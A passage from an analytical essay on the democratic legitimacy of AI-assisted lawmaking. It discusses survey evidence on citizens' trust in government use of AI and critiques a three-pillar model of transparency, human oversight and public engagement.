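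Reading about the benefits of AI, rather than about human work, raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also made people feel less in control, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When the description included a risk, trust fell below its level for human work, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. About two-thirds of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success." A government may win support for AI through early benefits, then lose it as people learn about the drawbacks. This remains a prediction, because the experiment didn't follow anyone over time. The experiment also concerned decisions about individuals, who may feel a loss of control more strongly than citizens reading about a new statute.

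These opinions matter in practice, because people are more likely to obey laws they consider rightful. But acceptance doesn't establish normative legitimacy. If one paragraph can raise or lower people's trust, their approval may only reflect how much the government has told them. Citizens may also accept an AI-written law because they don't know that AI wrote it, or because its burdens fall on other people. Likewise, a law that MPs had debated and understood would not lose its authority even if most British voters disliked MPs using AI for research.

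Citizens' approval can do more to legitimise an AI-assisted law when they give it in a binding vote than when they give it in a survey. A survey respondent decides nothing and has little reason to find out what she is endorsing. In a referendum on whether an AI system should set a particular fee, voters would be authorising the system, and would at least have heard a campaign on both sides. Later voters would still need a way to withdraw that authority, and someone would have to act on their decision.

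### Oversight as one of three pillars

Each of these grounds leaves something for people to decide, so it may be better to combine them with oversight than to choose between them. Frimpong (2025), in *Algorithmic Lawmaking and the Question of Democratic Legitimacy*, proposes a way to do this. The paper is a preprint that other scholars have not formally reviewed, and it offers a framework without testing it. Its Triadic Legitimacy Model holds that the legitimacy of AI-assisted law depends on three pillars:

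- *Transparency and explainability.* Outsiders can audit the AI system, and citizens can learn how it affected a draft.
- *Human oversight and accountability.* Elected officials keep the final decision, can overrule the system, and answer for the result.
- *Public engagement and inclusion.* Citizens can contribute to the law, including people whom lawmakers often overlook.

In the model, each pillar depends on the others. If officials oversee AI without listening to the public, the result may be rule by experts, and citizens cannot contribute usefully if they don't know what the AI did. Frimpong also thinks oversight matters more when the stakes are higher, so AI could do more of the work on an administrative update than on a criminal law.

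The model explains problems that a critic would miss by asking only whether a human had the final say. The UAE's plan promises human control at every stage, but the public can only comment, so the third pillar is weak. Porto Alegre's elected council voted for the water-meter ordinance, but Rosário's secrecy removed the first pillar.

The model is less helpful when the pillars conflict or one is partly missing. It has no rule for how much consultation a minor regulation needs, or for whether full disclosure can make up for a hurried review. Its standard is also sometimes whether citizens trust a law and sometimes whether they should. These can differ, because a government could win citizens' trust with a friendly chatbot and a misleading explanation. Many laws written entirely by people would also fail the third pillar, since legislatures often pass bills without outside consultation.

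The pillars are also not equally important. Transparency and engagement can improve a decision, but only the second pillar reserves the final say for elected officials. If a government published every prompt and consulted every citizen, and then let a model choose the final text, it would satisfy the other two pillars, but no elected official would have decided what the law should be.
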